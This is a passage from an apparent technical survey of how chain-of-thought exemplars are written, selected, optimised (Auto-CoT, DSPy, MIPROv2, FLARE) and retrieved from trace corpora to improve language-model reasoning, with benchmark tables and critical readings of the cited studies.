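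Several of the accounts can be true at once. The Bayesian formula describes the output of an ideal predictor, and attention heads are parts of the model that might approximate that output. In noise-free linear regression, repeated gradient steps starting from zero weights lead to the same prediction as Bayesian inference with a suitable bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Dong and colleagues' task vectors are also compatible with gradient descent, since in their small models the vectors act as additional exemplars for the later layers.

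The accounts differ more on whether exemplars can teach a model something new, a question Brown and colleagues left open in 2020. On the Bayesian account, exemplars can only select among tasks the model already has. On the gradient descent account, the model could fit a mapping it has never encountered. Yin and Wang's transformers fall between the two, since they followed a new sequence of steps but had already learned each step.

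## Writing, generating and optimising a fixed set of traces

The simplest way to use exemplars is to put the same set before every new problem. The developer prepares the traces once and, with perhaps only eight of them, can work carefully on each. But the same eight have to suit every problem the model will face, so it matters where they come from and how the developer chooses them.

### Where the traces come from

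| Source | What it needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Someone who knows the task | Hours of skilled work | Quality varies with the writer |
| The target model, with an answer check | Problems with known answers | Several attempts per usable trace | Covers only problems the model can already solve |
| A stronger model | Access to its full reasoning | A higher price per attempt | Its steps may be unfamiliar to the target model |

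On the coin task, traces written by two of Wei and colleagues' annotators produced scores 28 points apart, which shows how much the writer can matter. Writing traces is also slow enough that people reuse them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had used one hand-written set for five of six arithmetic benchmarks.

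Generating traces with the target model requires known answers but no written reasoning. The model attempts each problem, and software keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. If the model solves 40% of the problems, eight usable traces take about 20 attempts. The traces are in the model's own style, which seems to be an advantage in many-shot prompts too. A stronger model can add traces for problems that the target model fails, but several closed models show users only summaries of their reasoning, which limits their use as sources of traces.

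A trace can reach the correct answer through faulty steps. One that finds the area of a 2-by-2 square by adding its length and width gets 4, which is correct, but the same method gives 8 for a 3-by-5 rectangle, whose area is 15. How many faulty traces pass the check depends on how likely they are to reach the right answer by chance. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are faulty and sound traces always reach the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, faulty traces will be right about half the time, so the check keeps 80 sound traces and about 10 faulty ones. If the answer is a number that faulty traces reach only 1% of the time, about one in 400 of the kept traces is faulty.

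Another shortcut is to give a model the answer and ask it for a justification. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, did this for writing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions. With randomly chosen exemplars, the justifications added text but changed the precision of GPT-3.5-turbo's first option by only −0.8 to +3.1 points across six benchmarks.

### Auto-CoT and complexity-based selection

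Zhang and colleagues worked without any known answers, using only the test questions and traces that a version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, wrote after "Let's think step by step". On 600 MultiArith problems, 128 of these traces (21%) ended in a wrong answer. The mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of problem. When the researchers sorted the questions into eight groups by similarity, one group had an error rate of 52%. A prompt with several exemplars from that group would repeat the same mistake several times.

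Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore takes one exemplar from each group:

1. Compute an embedding for every question and divide the questions into k clusters, usually eight, with a standard algorithm called k-means.
2. In each cluster, start with the question closest to the centre and have the model write a trace for it.
3. Accept the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the trace at most five steps. Otherwise move on to the next closest question.
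4. Put the k accepted exemplars before every test question.

Auto-CoT matched or beat hand-written traces on all ten benchmarks tested, though by one point or less on eight of them. On GSM8K it scored 47.9%, against 46.9% for hand-written traces. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, it scored higher on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%) but lower on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). So the method saved labour more than it raised accuracy. Its accuracy on MultiArith hardly fell when half of the exemplars had wrong answers, but wrong exemplars did more damage when they came from the test question's own cluster. Mistakes spread across clusters may do less harm because they do not all demonstrate the same wrong method.

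A later method, *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), clusters the model's errors instead of the questions and keeps only explanations verified to correct those errors.

Clustering covers different topics but ignores difficulty. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) found that on GSM8K clustering picked mostly problems with three or four steps, and scored 2.6 points below the paper's own selection method. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, selected for difficulty by choosing the eight training problems whose traces had the most steps, counting each line as a step. On GSM8K these traces averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the hand-written set. The table gives accuracies in per cent. MathQA is a benchmark of word problems with noisy annotations.

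| Model and benchmark | Hand-written | Random | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Codex, GSM8K | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Codex, MathQA | 29.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Codex, MultiArith | 95.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 |

The largest gain was 18 points on MathQA, where the hand-written exemplars came from outside the benchmark. Replacing them with eight drawn at random from MathQA's training set was enough to gain 11 of those points.

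Longer traces also make the prompt longer, so Fu and colleagues tested length separately on 200 validation problems. On GSM8K, eight exemplars with nine steps each scored 58.5%, while 24 exemplars with three steps each, also 72 steps in total, scored 51%. The eight longest exemplars by character count scored 57%, three problems fewer than those with the most steps. The same comparison on MathQA showed a larger gap, 42.5% to 31%. Models with 11 billion parameters or fewer gained little or nothing from the complex exemplars.

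Auto-CoT selects short traces and complexity-based selection uses long ones, and each rule suits the source of its traces. Auto-CoT's traces were unchecked, and long ones were more often wrong. Fu and colleagues used human-written traces, so they could choose long ones with less risk. Both rules date from a time when models needed exemplars to reason at length, and neither shows whether a particular set works.

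### Choosing a set by search

A developer can measure that directly. Let P be a pool of exemplars, V a set of validation problems with known answers, and f(S, x) the model's answer to problem x when the prompt contains the set S. The aim is to find

S* = argmax (1/|V|) Σ 1[f(S, x) = y], summed over the pairs (x, y) in V

where S ranges over all sets of k exemplars from P, and 1[…] equals one if the answer is right and zero otherwise. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, state the problem in this form, with an instruction as an additional part of the prompt. Nothing in the formula requires access to the model's parameters, so it also applies to models that users can reach only through a paid interface.

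There are too many possible sets to test them all. A pool of 100 exemplars contains about 186 billion sets of eight, or about 7.5 quadrillion if order matters. Scoring each unordered set on 100 validation problems would take nearly 19 trillion model calls, or about 590 years at a thousand calls a second. The score of one set is also a poor predictor of the score of another, because exemplars interact.

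Random search works better than one might expect from these numbers, because a developer needs only a good set, and good sets may be common. If software draws N sets at random, the chance that at least one is in the best 5% is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 81% for N = 32. Recognising that set is harder, because validation scores are noisy. Scoring also costs money. In 2022, Fu and colleagues paid $6 to $8 for one pass over 200 validation problems with GPT-3, so scoring 32 sets would have cost at least $190.

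### Bootstrapped exemplars in DSPy

Many applications call a model several times in a row, for example once to write a search query and again to answer from the results. Developers used to write a long prompt for each call by trial and error. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a framework in which they declare the inputs and outputs of each call, and a compiler assembles the prompts. The compiler needs exemplars for every call, but developers rarely have correct answers for the intermediate calls.

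The framework gets them by bootstrapping, which is answer-checked generation applied to the whole program:

1. Pick a training problem at random and run the program on it, with either the target model or a stronger "teacher".
2. Record the input and output of every call, including any reasoning trace.
3. Score the final output. If it reaches a threshold, keep each recorded input and output as an exemplar for that call. Otherwise discard the run.
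4. Repeat until there are enough exemplars for one set, then build further sets from other random problems.

The simplest optimiser, bootstrap random search, scores each of these sets on validation problems and returns the best. Like any method that checks only answers, it can accept traces with faulty steps. The risk is greater here because a program can recover from a bad search query and still give the right answer. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) assume that every step of a successful run is correct. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its own teacher on most tasks, and the stronger GPT-4o as the teacher on two harder ones.

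### MIPROv2

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended the search to instructions as well as exemplars. In the current version, MIPROv2, the optimiser works in three stages:

1. It bootstraps several candidate sets for each call. By default a set has up to four bootstrapped exemplars and up to four taken directly from the training data, which usually lack traces.
2. A language model drafts candidate instructions. Its prompt contains a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, some bootstrapped exemplars and a random tip such as "be concise".
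3. The optimiser searches for the best combination of instructions and sets. In each trial it picks a combination, scores it on 35 validation problems and uses the result to guide later picks. Every five trials it scores the combination with the best average so far on all the validation problems, and at the end it returns the one with the highest full score.

The third stage uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a quick-to-evaluate statistical model of how the score depends on the choices. This version favours options that were common in high-scoring trials and rare in the others. Using small batches reduces the compute for each trial but makes the scores noisy. At a true accuracy of 70%, a score on 35 problems has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The optimiser therefore averages over trials and checks the best candidates on the full set.

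MIPROv2 also makes the search manageable by choosing among ready-made sets of exemplars. With ten sets and ten instructions for a single call, there are only 100 combinations. But the optimiser cannot replace one bad exemplar in an otherwise good set.

According to DSPy's documentation, a typical simple optimisation run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes. The documentation recommends plain bootstrapping with about 10 examples, random search with 50 or more, and MIPROv2 with 200 or more.

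### Exemplars compared with instructions

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared optimised exemplars with optimised instructions on seven tasks, using Llama 3 8B. The table gives the best test score from each type of optimiser on five of these tasks.

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions | Exemplars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: questions that need two Wikipedia articles | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
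| HoVer: finding evidence for a claim | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe: logic with nested negation | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Heart Disease: diagnosis from patient data | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| HotPotQA with a different answer format for each type of answer | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

Exemplars helped most where the task was easier to show than to describe. The starting instruction for Heart Disease gave no diagnostic criteria, and the instruction optimiser could not infer them. Instructions did better on the last task, which had too many formatting rules for a few exemplars to show.

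Wan and colleagues reached a similar result on more than 20 reasoning tasks with Google's PaLM 2, giving each method 32 validation runs. Random search over self-generated exemplars, with "Let's think step by step" as the only instruction, beat elaborately optimised instructions with random exemplars. Optimising both the instructions and the exemplars did best. They also noticed that instruction optimisers sometimes wrote examples into their instructions, and that these examples contributed more than the rest of the text.

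These models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions better. In *FLARE*, Sundararaman, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) present their results with OpenAI's GPT-5 models as evidence that few-shot optimisation still matters. But they did not compare optimised exemplar sets with optimised instructions. Both FLARE and its main rival, GEPA, rewrite an instruction. GEPA does this by having a model reflect on failed attempts. In FLARE, the rewriting model also receives a fixed set of labelled examples (50 in the emotion task below), every validation problem, and whether the best prompt so far got each problem right. The table gives test scores.

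| Task and model | GEPA | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, GPT-5-Chat | 42.2 | 52.2 |
| Choosing and calling software tools, GPT-5-Chat | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| Labelling emotions in short texts, GPT-5.1 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.1 | 31.9 | 38.2 |

FLARE scored higher than GEPA in all ten combinations of task and model. The gap in the last row overstates FLARE's advantage, because its runs started from a higher baseline and the two methods gained almost the same amount, 1.6 and 1.5 points. On the emotion task, FLARE used about 2.3 times as many evaluation calls as GEPA did with its larger budget.

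The results suggest that concrete examples help a model write better instructions. FLARE's finished emotion prompt also quotes many labelled texts, which are in effect exemplars, much as Wan and colleagues observed. No experiment removed those texts to measure their share of the gain. Sundararaman and colleagues also did not run MIPROv2, citing GEPA's better results elsewhere. This evidence therefore does not show whether a set of exemplars found by search beats a good instruction on GPT-5-class models.

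### Overfitting and the third set of problems

The highest validation score in a search tends to overstate the chosen exemplar set's true accuracy, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose that 32 exemplar sets all have a true accuracy of 70% and that their scores vary independently. The best score will average about 83% on 50 validation problems and about 75% on 300. Real sets tend to fail on the same problems, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

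The emotion task is an extreme case. By FLARE's twentieth rewrite, the prompt produced no errors on the validation set, but it scored 52.7% on 5,408 test texts (micro-F1, which penalises both missing and extra labels). A section of the prompt headed "MEMORIZE" listed particular texts with their labels, including one that the model had earlier got wrong in validation.

For this reason a developer needs three separate sets of problems. The developer takes candidate exemplars from the training set, chooses between them using the validation set, and measures the winner once on the test set. DSPy's documentation suggests using 20% of the development data for training and 80% for validation, roughly the reverse of the usual split for neural networks. A prompt needs only a few exemplars, so most of the data can be used to compare them reliably.

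In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report that 17 runs of an instruction optimiser gained an average of 7.9 points on validation problems and 5.2 on test problems. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation got worse on the test. When the researchers let the optimiser use the test problems as feedback, accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% otherwise. A developer who checks the test score and then revises the prompt creates a milder version of the same problem. FLARE's 52.7% is slightly affected too, since it is the best of eight test scores, one for each size of validation set.

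Optimising a prompt on very little data can make it worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is too large to be due to that alone. Exemplar search on larger sets seems safer. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used random search with 500 training problems to find exemplars for HotPotQA, and these scored 48.6% in training and 45.8% on the test.

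A third set from the same source still cannot reveal every failure. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow longer and collect narrow instructions tied to particular samples. Such a prompt can keep its score on new problems of the same kind but lose accuracy on harder or slightly different ones. If users will bring such problems, the test set has to include them.

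## Retrieving traces for each new problem

A developer with a large collection of solved problems can use software to pick new exemplars for each problem instead of reusing a fixed set. For a question about number bases, the software can add solved questions about number bases to the prompt. Engineers already do this with documents, mostly to supply facts, and call it retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Here the stored texts are reasoning traces, and the collection is called a trace corpus.

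The procedure has six steps, of which the developer carries out the first three only once:

1. Build the corpus, usually by running a strong model on many problems and saving its traces.
2. Remove stored problems that match or nearly match the test problems. Researchers call this decontamination.
3. Embed the corpus. An encoder, a model much smaller than most language models, turns each stored item into an embedding, a vector that represents its content.
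4. When a new problem arrives, embed it with the same encoder and find the k stored items whose embeddings lie closest.
5. Insert those items into the prompt, usually before the problem.
6. Let the frozen model write its trace and answer.

### Cosine similarity

"Closest" usually means having the highest cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

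It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the new problem's embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Stored item | Embedding | Length | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| B | (5, 12) | 13 | 56 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
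| C | (4, −3) | 5 | 7 | 7/25 = 0.28 |

With k = 2, the software inserts A and B. B has the largest dot product only because its vector is long, and dividing by the lengths removes that advantage. Straight-line distance would give a third ranking, with C (6.0 away) ahead of B (9.1). All three measures give the same ranking if the encoder scales every embedding to length one, because then |u − v|² = 2 − 2 sim(u, v).

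A high similarity score means that two texts are alike in whatever the encoder has learned to represent, often topic and wording. Two problems that need the same method may share neither, and in some experiments dissimilar exemplars work better than similar ones.

### Nearest neighbours and trained retrievers

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) began by observing that GPT-3's accuracy varied with the exemplars in its prompt. When GPT-3 labelled short texts as positive or negative, five random sets of exemplars gave accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions, using the ten exemplars nearest to each question gave 46% accuracy, while using the ten farthest gave 31%.

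They then tested nearest neighbours as exemplars on several tasks. When GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative, using exemplars from a different labelled dataset, its accuracy was 92.0% with the three nearest neighbours and 88.0% with random exemplars. A majority vote of the neighbours' labels, without GPT-3, was only 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, so GPT-3 was not just copying the labels in its prompt. Accuracy rose to 93.4% when the encoder used to find neighbours was fine-tuned on positive and negative texts, but fell slightly when it was fine-tuned for other language tasks, so which texts should count as similar depends on the task.

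Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained the retriever to find exemplars that help the model. For a training problem x with correct output y, a language model scores each candidate exemplar e by the probability it gives to y when e is in the prompt:

score(e) = p(y | e, x)

The retriever learns to place x close to high-scoring exemplars and far from low-scoring ones. This substantially improved results on three tasks, but it requires many model calls before it can be used on real problems. The more recent studies below all use ready-made encoders.

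### Decontamination

If the corpus contains a test problem, similarity retrieval will almost certainly find it, and the test will then measure how well the system looks up answers. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* when they used ordinary web search as one of their comparison methods. Many of the pages it returned contained the answers to the test problems, so they restricted the search to pages from before 2024.

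*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* describes a filter that finds overlap by comparing runs of 13 consecutive tokens. It divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in either, and removes a stored item if the result exceeds 0.05 for any test problem. The filter removed about 1.8% of the items. A problem of 40 tokens contains 28 such runs. Changing one token in the middle leaves 15 shared runs out of 41 distinct ones, a score of 0.37, so the filter still catches the copy. Changing every tenth token leaves no shared runs, so the filter misses the copy. The researchers therefore also relied on dates, since the problems in their main mathematics test came out after the collections they used to build the corpus.

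Embeddings can catch reworded problems. In *ThinkRetrieve*, Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) removed exact matches and then every stored problem with a cosine similarity above 0.90 to any test problem. This cut about 600,000 candidates to 309,609. One removed problem, with a similarity of 0.956, had the same square and heptagon as a test problem but asked for the exterior angle instead of the interior one. Another problem, at 0.898, was kept. It asked for the coefficients when sin³θ is written as a sum of sines of multiples of θ, while the test problem asked for one coefficient in the same kind of expansion of sin⁷x.

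Whether to keep the sin³θ problem in the corpus is a matter of judgement. Its solution demonstrates the method the test problem requires, as retrieval is meant to do, but a user with an unusual problem may have nothing so similar in the corpus. Singh and colleagues also excluded every stored problem with the same final answer as the test problem. Accuracy did not fall on the subset they checked, so the model was not simply copying answers. This control does not measure how much of the gain depends on having such similar problems in the corpus.

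### Raw and rewritten traces

*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* tests the basic procedure on large models, using two corpora. One has about 59,000 problems, 90% of them in math, with traces from Google's Gemini-2-thinking. The other has 114,000, including 20,000 on programming, with traces from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

Raw traces are long and full of detours, so the researchers also had a cheap model, Gemini-2-Flash-Lite, rewrite each one in three ways. The table shows how the rewrites changed a trace for a problem that asks how many coins were flipped if the probability of at most one tail is 3/16 (the answer is 5). The lengths are averages over the smaller corpus.

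| Version | What it keeps | In the coin problem | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Everything | The full derivation, with its repetitions | 1,641 |
| Structured steps | At most seven reusable steps | Set (1 + n)/2ⁿ equal to 3/16, test whole numbers, show that only one works | 239 |
| Central insight | An outline, the key decisions and one main idea | Turn the condition into an equation and search the whole numbers | 261 |
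| Likely mistakes | Tempting errors, checks and a brief correct approach | Do not assume that there is only one solution | 454 |

All three rewrites of the smaller corpus cost $64.74 in total, not counting the original traces.

For each test problem, the software put the three nearest items before the question. The next table gives percentage accuracy on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI.

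| Retrieved material | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages from the web and other general sources | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Whole raw traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 512-token pieces of raw traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Structured steps | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
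| Central insight | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains. With pieces of raw traces, Gemini-2.5-Flash's score rose from 53.3% to 80.0%, a gain of 26.7 percentage points, or 50% of its original score. GPT-5's score rose by 5 points, or 5.8%. The largest figure in the abstract, 56.3%, is Gemini-2.5-Flash's relative gain with the central-insight rewrite, where its score rose by 30 points.

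GPT-5's gain is three problems out of 60, which could easily be chance, and passages from GitHub produced the same score. Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain of 16 problems is too large to be chance. The paper describes the AIME scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60. Averages over eight attempts would almost never do that, so the scores may be less precise than the description implies.

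General documents were less reliable than traces. Of the eight document sources tested, only CompactDS, a varied collection of more than 639 million documents, improved all three models on AIME. It improved each of them less than pieces of traces did. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), the best form of trace for each model raised scores by 3 to 4 points. The best document source matched that gain in two of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The best trace form and document source were both picked after the results were known, which biases both gains upward.

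Rewrites from the larger corpus, which has 114,000 problems, usually scored lower than those from the smaller one, though the two corpora also differ in their problems and in the model that wrote the traces. A poor choice of traces can lower scores sharply. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the traces for the smaller corpus, GPT-5's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 83.8% to 52.0%.

### The output limit and smaller models

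Part of Gemini-2.5-Flash's large gain may come from the output limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, which the researchers set for every model. In their case study, a problem from the 2026 AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash began correctly without retrieval, but all eight attempts stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With three "likely mistakes" notes in the prompt, seven of eight attempts were correct. The solution depends on factorising 4,040 as 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, but the notes, at least in the shortened form the paper prints, don't mention factorising and mostly warn against careless assumptions in set theory.

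The notes may have helped more by letting the model finish within its limit than by teaching it a method. That is a real benefit for a user with the same limit, but raising the limit might help as much without retrieval. The experiments do not include that comparison.

An appendix reports results for smaller models on MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

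| Retrieved material | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 73.6 | 63.0 | 47.5 |
| Pieces of raw traces | 48.1 | 74.7 | 61.0 | 45.0 |
| Structured steps | 53.5 | 80.4 | 72.2 | 61.1 |

Raw traces lowered the scores of the two models specialised in mathematics, while structured steps raised all four scores by 7 to 14 points. None of these models reasons at length as GPT-5 does, so a short list of steps may add more to what they would write unaided. MATH is older than the corpus, so the date safeguard does not apply.

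### Procedures for parts of a problem

A stored problem rarely matches a new one as a whole, but the two may share a step. Wu and colleagues therefore split traces into parts. They took one trace per question from Nvidia's public collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces. They then used QwQ-32B to list the general subquestions answered in each trace, about ten on average, and to write a procedure of about 200 tokens for each subquestion. This produced 32 million pairs of subquestion and procedure.

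Retrieval takes place inside the model's reasoning:

1. The software starts the reasoning with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The next sentence the model writes becomes the search query.
2. A retriever compares the query with the stored subquestions and returns the k closest pairs.
3. The software inserts one procedure into the reasoning and lets the model continue. It does this separately for each procedure, so with m attempts in total, each procedure gets about m/k of them.
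4. The software discards procedures that led to unusually long attempts, then keeps the n shortest of the remaining attempts. The reported score is the average accuracy of those n.

The last step relies on a rough tendency for models to write more when they are unsure.

One test problem is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model's query was "17 in base b is equal to what in decimal?", and the retrieved procedure was for converting a number from any base. Applying it to 17 and 97 gives b + 7 and 9b + 7. The procedure does not cover the rest of the solution, where b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70.

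Generating many attempts and keeping the short ones can raise accuracy without retrieval. Wu and colleagues therefore compared their method with a baseline that generates the same number of attempts and also keeps the shortest. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The results in the last two columns come from generating 30 attempts and keeping eight.

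| Model | No retrieval or selection | Shortest attempts | Shortest attempts with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 45.4 | 54.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4 | 65.0 | 69.6 |
| All three | 50.0 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

The abstract gives relative gains of 19.5% over no retrieval and 8.9% over the matched baseline, which correspond to 9.8 and 4.9 percentage points. Selecting short attempts thus accounts for half of the larger gain, and the procedures for the other half. Writing the query was not enough by itself, since OpenThinker3-7B scored 54.7% on the 2024 AIME when the software inserted an empty hint after the query, compared with 75.8% with real procedures and 64.7% for the baseline.

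The benefit disappeared with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which Nvidia appears to have trained on versions of the collection the procedures came from. Across three benchmarks, the model averaged 54.6% with procedures and 54.5% with the matched baseline. The comparison is loose because the exact training data are unknown, but it suggests that retrieval adds little once fine-tuning has covered the corpus.

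Wu and colleagues also tried retrieving whole traces, but their result conflicts with the gains from raw traces on AIME. Inserting the openings of the three nearest traces lowered the average from 50.0% to 44.4%, and inserting a summary of the nearest one lowered it to 45.1%. Several differences might explain the conflict. They used only the first 256 tokens of each trace, which usually contain a plan, whereas a 512-token piece can come from the part that works through the solution. Their models were mostly smaller and could write up to 32,768 tokens, so fewer answers would have been cut short. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

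### Retrieving repeatedly during reasoning

At the start of a problem, neither the model nor the retriever knows where the reasoning will go wrong. In ThinkRetrieve, Singh and colleagues let the model reason first and then look for a relevant exemplar:

1. The model reasons until it tries to stop, and the software asks it for an interim answer.
2. The software embeds the problem together with that answer and retrieves the closest solved problem.
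3. It inserts the solved problem into the reasoning, introduced by a prompt to check again, and the model continues.
4. The cycle repeats until the model has used its budget of tokens, to which the inserted text also counts.

The model first answered 1/6 to one probability problem, and it confirmed this wrong answer when told only to think again. It corrected the answer to 1/3 when given a similar solved problem that drew attention to a counting distinction.

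The comparisons separate several possible causes of improvement. The "Told to continue" condition extends the reasoning in the same way but inserts no exemplars. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Normal reasoning | Told to continue | Three exemplars before reasoning | Random exemplars during reasoning | ThinkRetrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
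| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.8 | 31.1 | 20.0 | 28.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.3 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 71.1 |

The "up to 60%" in the abstract is again a relative gain, and refers to Qwen3-1.7B's rise from 22.2% to 35.6%, which is 13.4 points, or four problems. Each figure is also a method's best result across all budgets, and choosing the budget on the test problems inflates the results in every column somewhat.

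Normal reasoning averaged 37.5% across the five models, and placing exemplars before the reasoning made almost no difference (37.8%). Telling the model to continue gave 42.0%, random exemplars 42.9% and ThinkRetrieve 47.6%. So about half of the gain over normal reasoning came from continuing, and most of the rest depended on the exemplar being relevant. On easier mathematics benchmarks, ThinkRetrieve beat normal reasoning by only 1 to 3 points.

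Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also lower its accuracy, which affects some of the comparisons. On the GSM8K word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 83% to 52% when it had to fill a budget of 22,000 tokens. With retrieved exemplars it scored 84% at that budget, but normal reasoning, with no exemplars or forced budget, scored 85.4%. The exemplars here only prevented the loss from the long budget.

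Singh and colleagues also found gains on SciQ, a set of science questions. Some of its test questions are known paraphrases of training questions, and the researchers had not removed them, so these gains are weaker evidence. They also warn that retrieval can backfire when a stored problem looks like the new one but differs in a crucial detail, because the model may then give the same wrong answer in every attempt.

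### Exemplars from other domains

All of these corpora cover the same subjects as the tests, at least in part. A user whose field has no collection of solved problems would have to borrow from another field. This may work, since Wu and colleagues found that procedures taken only from programming traces worked better than those taken only from mathematics traces, even on the 2024 AIME. They suggest that programming traces contain general techniques such as splitting a task into cases and checking constraints.

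Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, tested exemplars drawn from a different benchmark than the test problem. They used six benchmarks, five on logic and one, GSM8K, on arithmetic. The results depended strongly on the model and the pair of benchmarks. With embedding retrieval, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lost accuracy in only five of 25 pairings. Its accuracy on logic puzzles about ordering objects rose from 77.7% to 90.0% with exemplars from a set of deductive proofs. The 4-billion-parameter version lost accuracy in 13 pairings. Logic exemplars hardly improved any version's accuracy on GSM8K.

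The data fit a gradual trend with model size better than the study's "absorption threshold", a size above which borrowed exemplars reliably help. Across all tests, the correlation between a model's size and how steadily it improved with more exemplars was only about 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also compared embeddings with BM25, an older method that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The choice sometimes mattered a lot. Proof exemplars chosen by BM25 lowered the smallest Gemma model's score on the ordering puzzles by 19 points, while those chosen by embeddings left it about the same. But overall, the two methods performed about equally well across domains, averaging 66.7% and 66.6% in a pooled comparison over five other models.

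They argue that a borrowed exemplar produces the gains by repairing the structure of the model's reasoning. In one case, Gemma skipped a step in a chain of deductions but included it when given an exemplar with a compatible chain. The wider evidence is thin because they analyzed structure only for problems that the exemplars had fixed. They also did not test random exemplars from the other domain, which might have helped just by showing short, orderly deductions.

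### What to index, what to insert and when to retrieve

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval worked better when the retriever compared smaller units of text than whole problems. With the distilled Llama model, their full method averaged 44.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for sampling without retrieval. The average fell to 43.8% when the search used the original problem instead of the model's own query, and to 43.1% when the corpus had one entry per problem instead of one per subquestion, so most of this model's small gain depended on splitting problems into subquestions. The model's own query helped most on programming problems, whose long descriptions contain formats and examples that have little to do with the solution method. Queries that included the problem's particular numbers were too narrow and returned irrelevant procedures.

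The choice of encoder seems to matter less for reasoning problems than it did for GPT-3 and film reviews. Singh and colleagues tried three encoders on 500 mathematics problems, and the results were within half a point of each other. Leaving the interim answer out of the query had a slightly larger effect, lowering the score by 0.8 points.

The best text to insert depends on the task and the model. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* compares inserting pieces of traces with inserting the final solutions that the same model wrote after them. On AIME, GPT-5 scored 91.7% with traces. With solutions it scored 81.7%, which was lower than its score without retrieval. On programming problems, Gemini-2.5-Flash did better with solutions (56.4%) than with traces (48.0%), perhaps because finished code is easier to adapt than a discussion of it.

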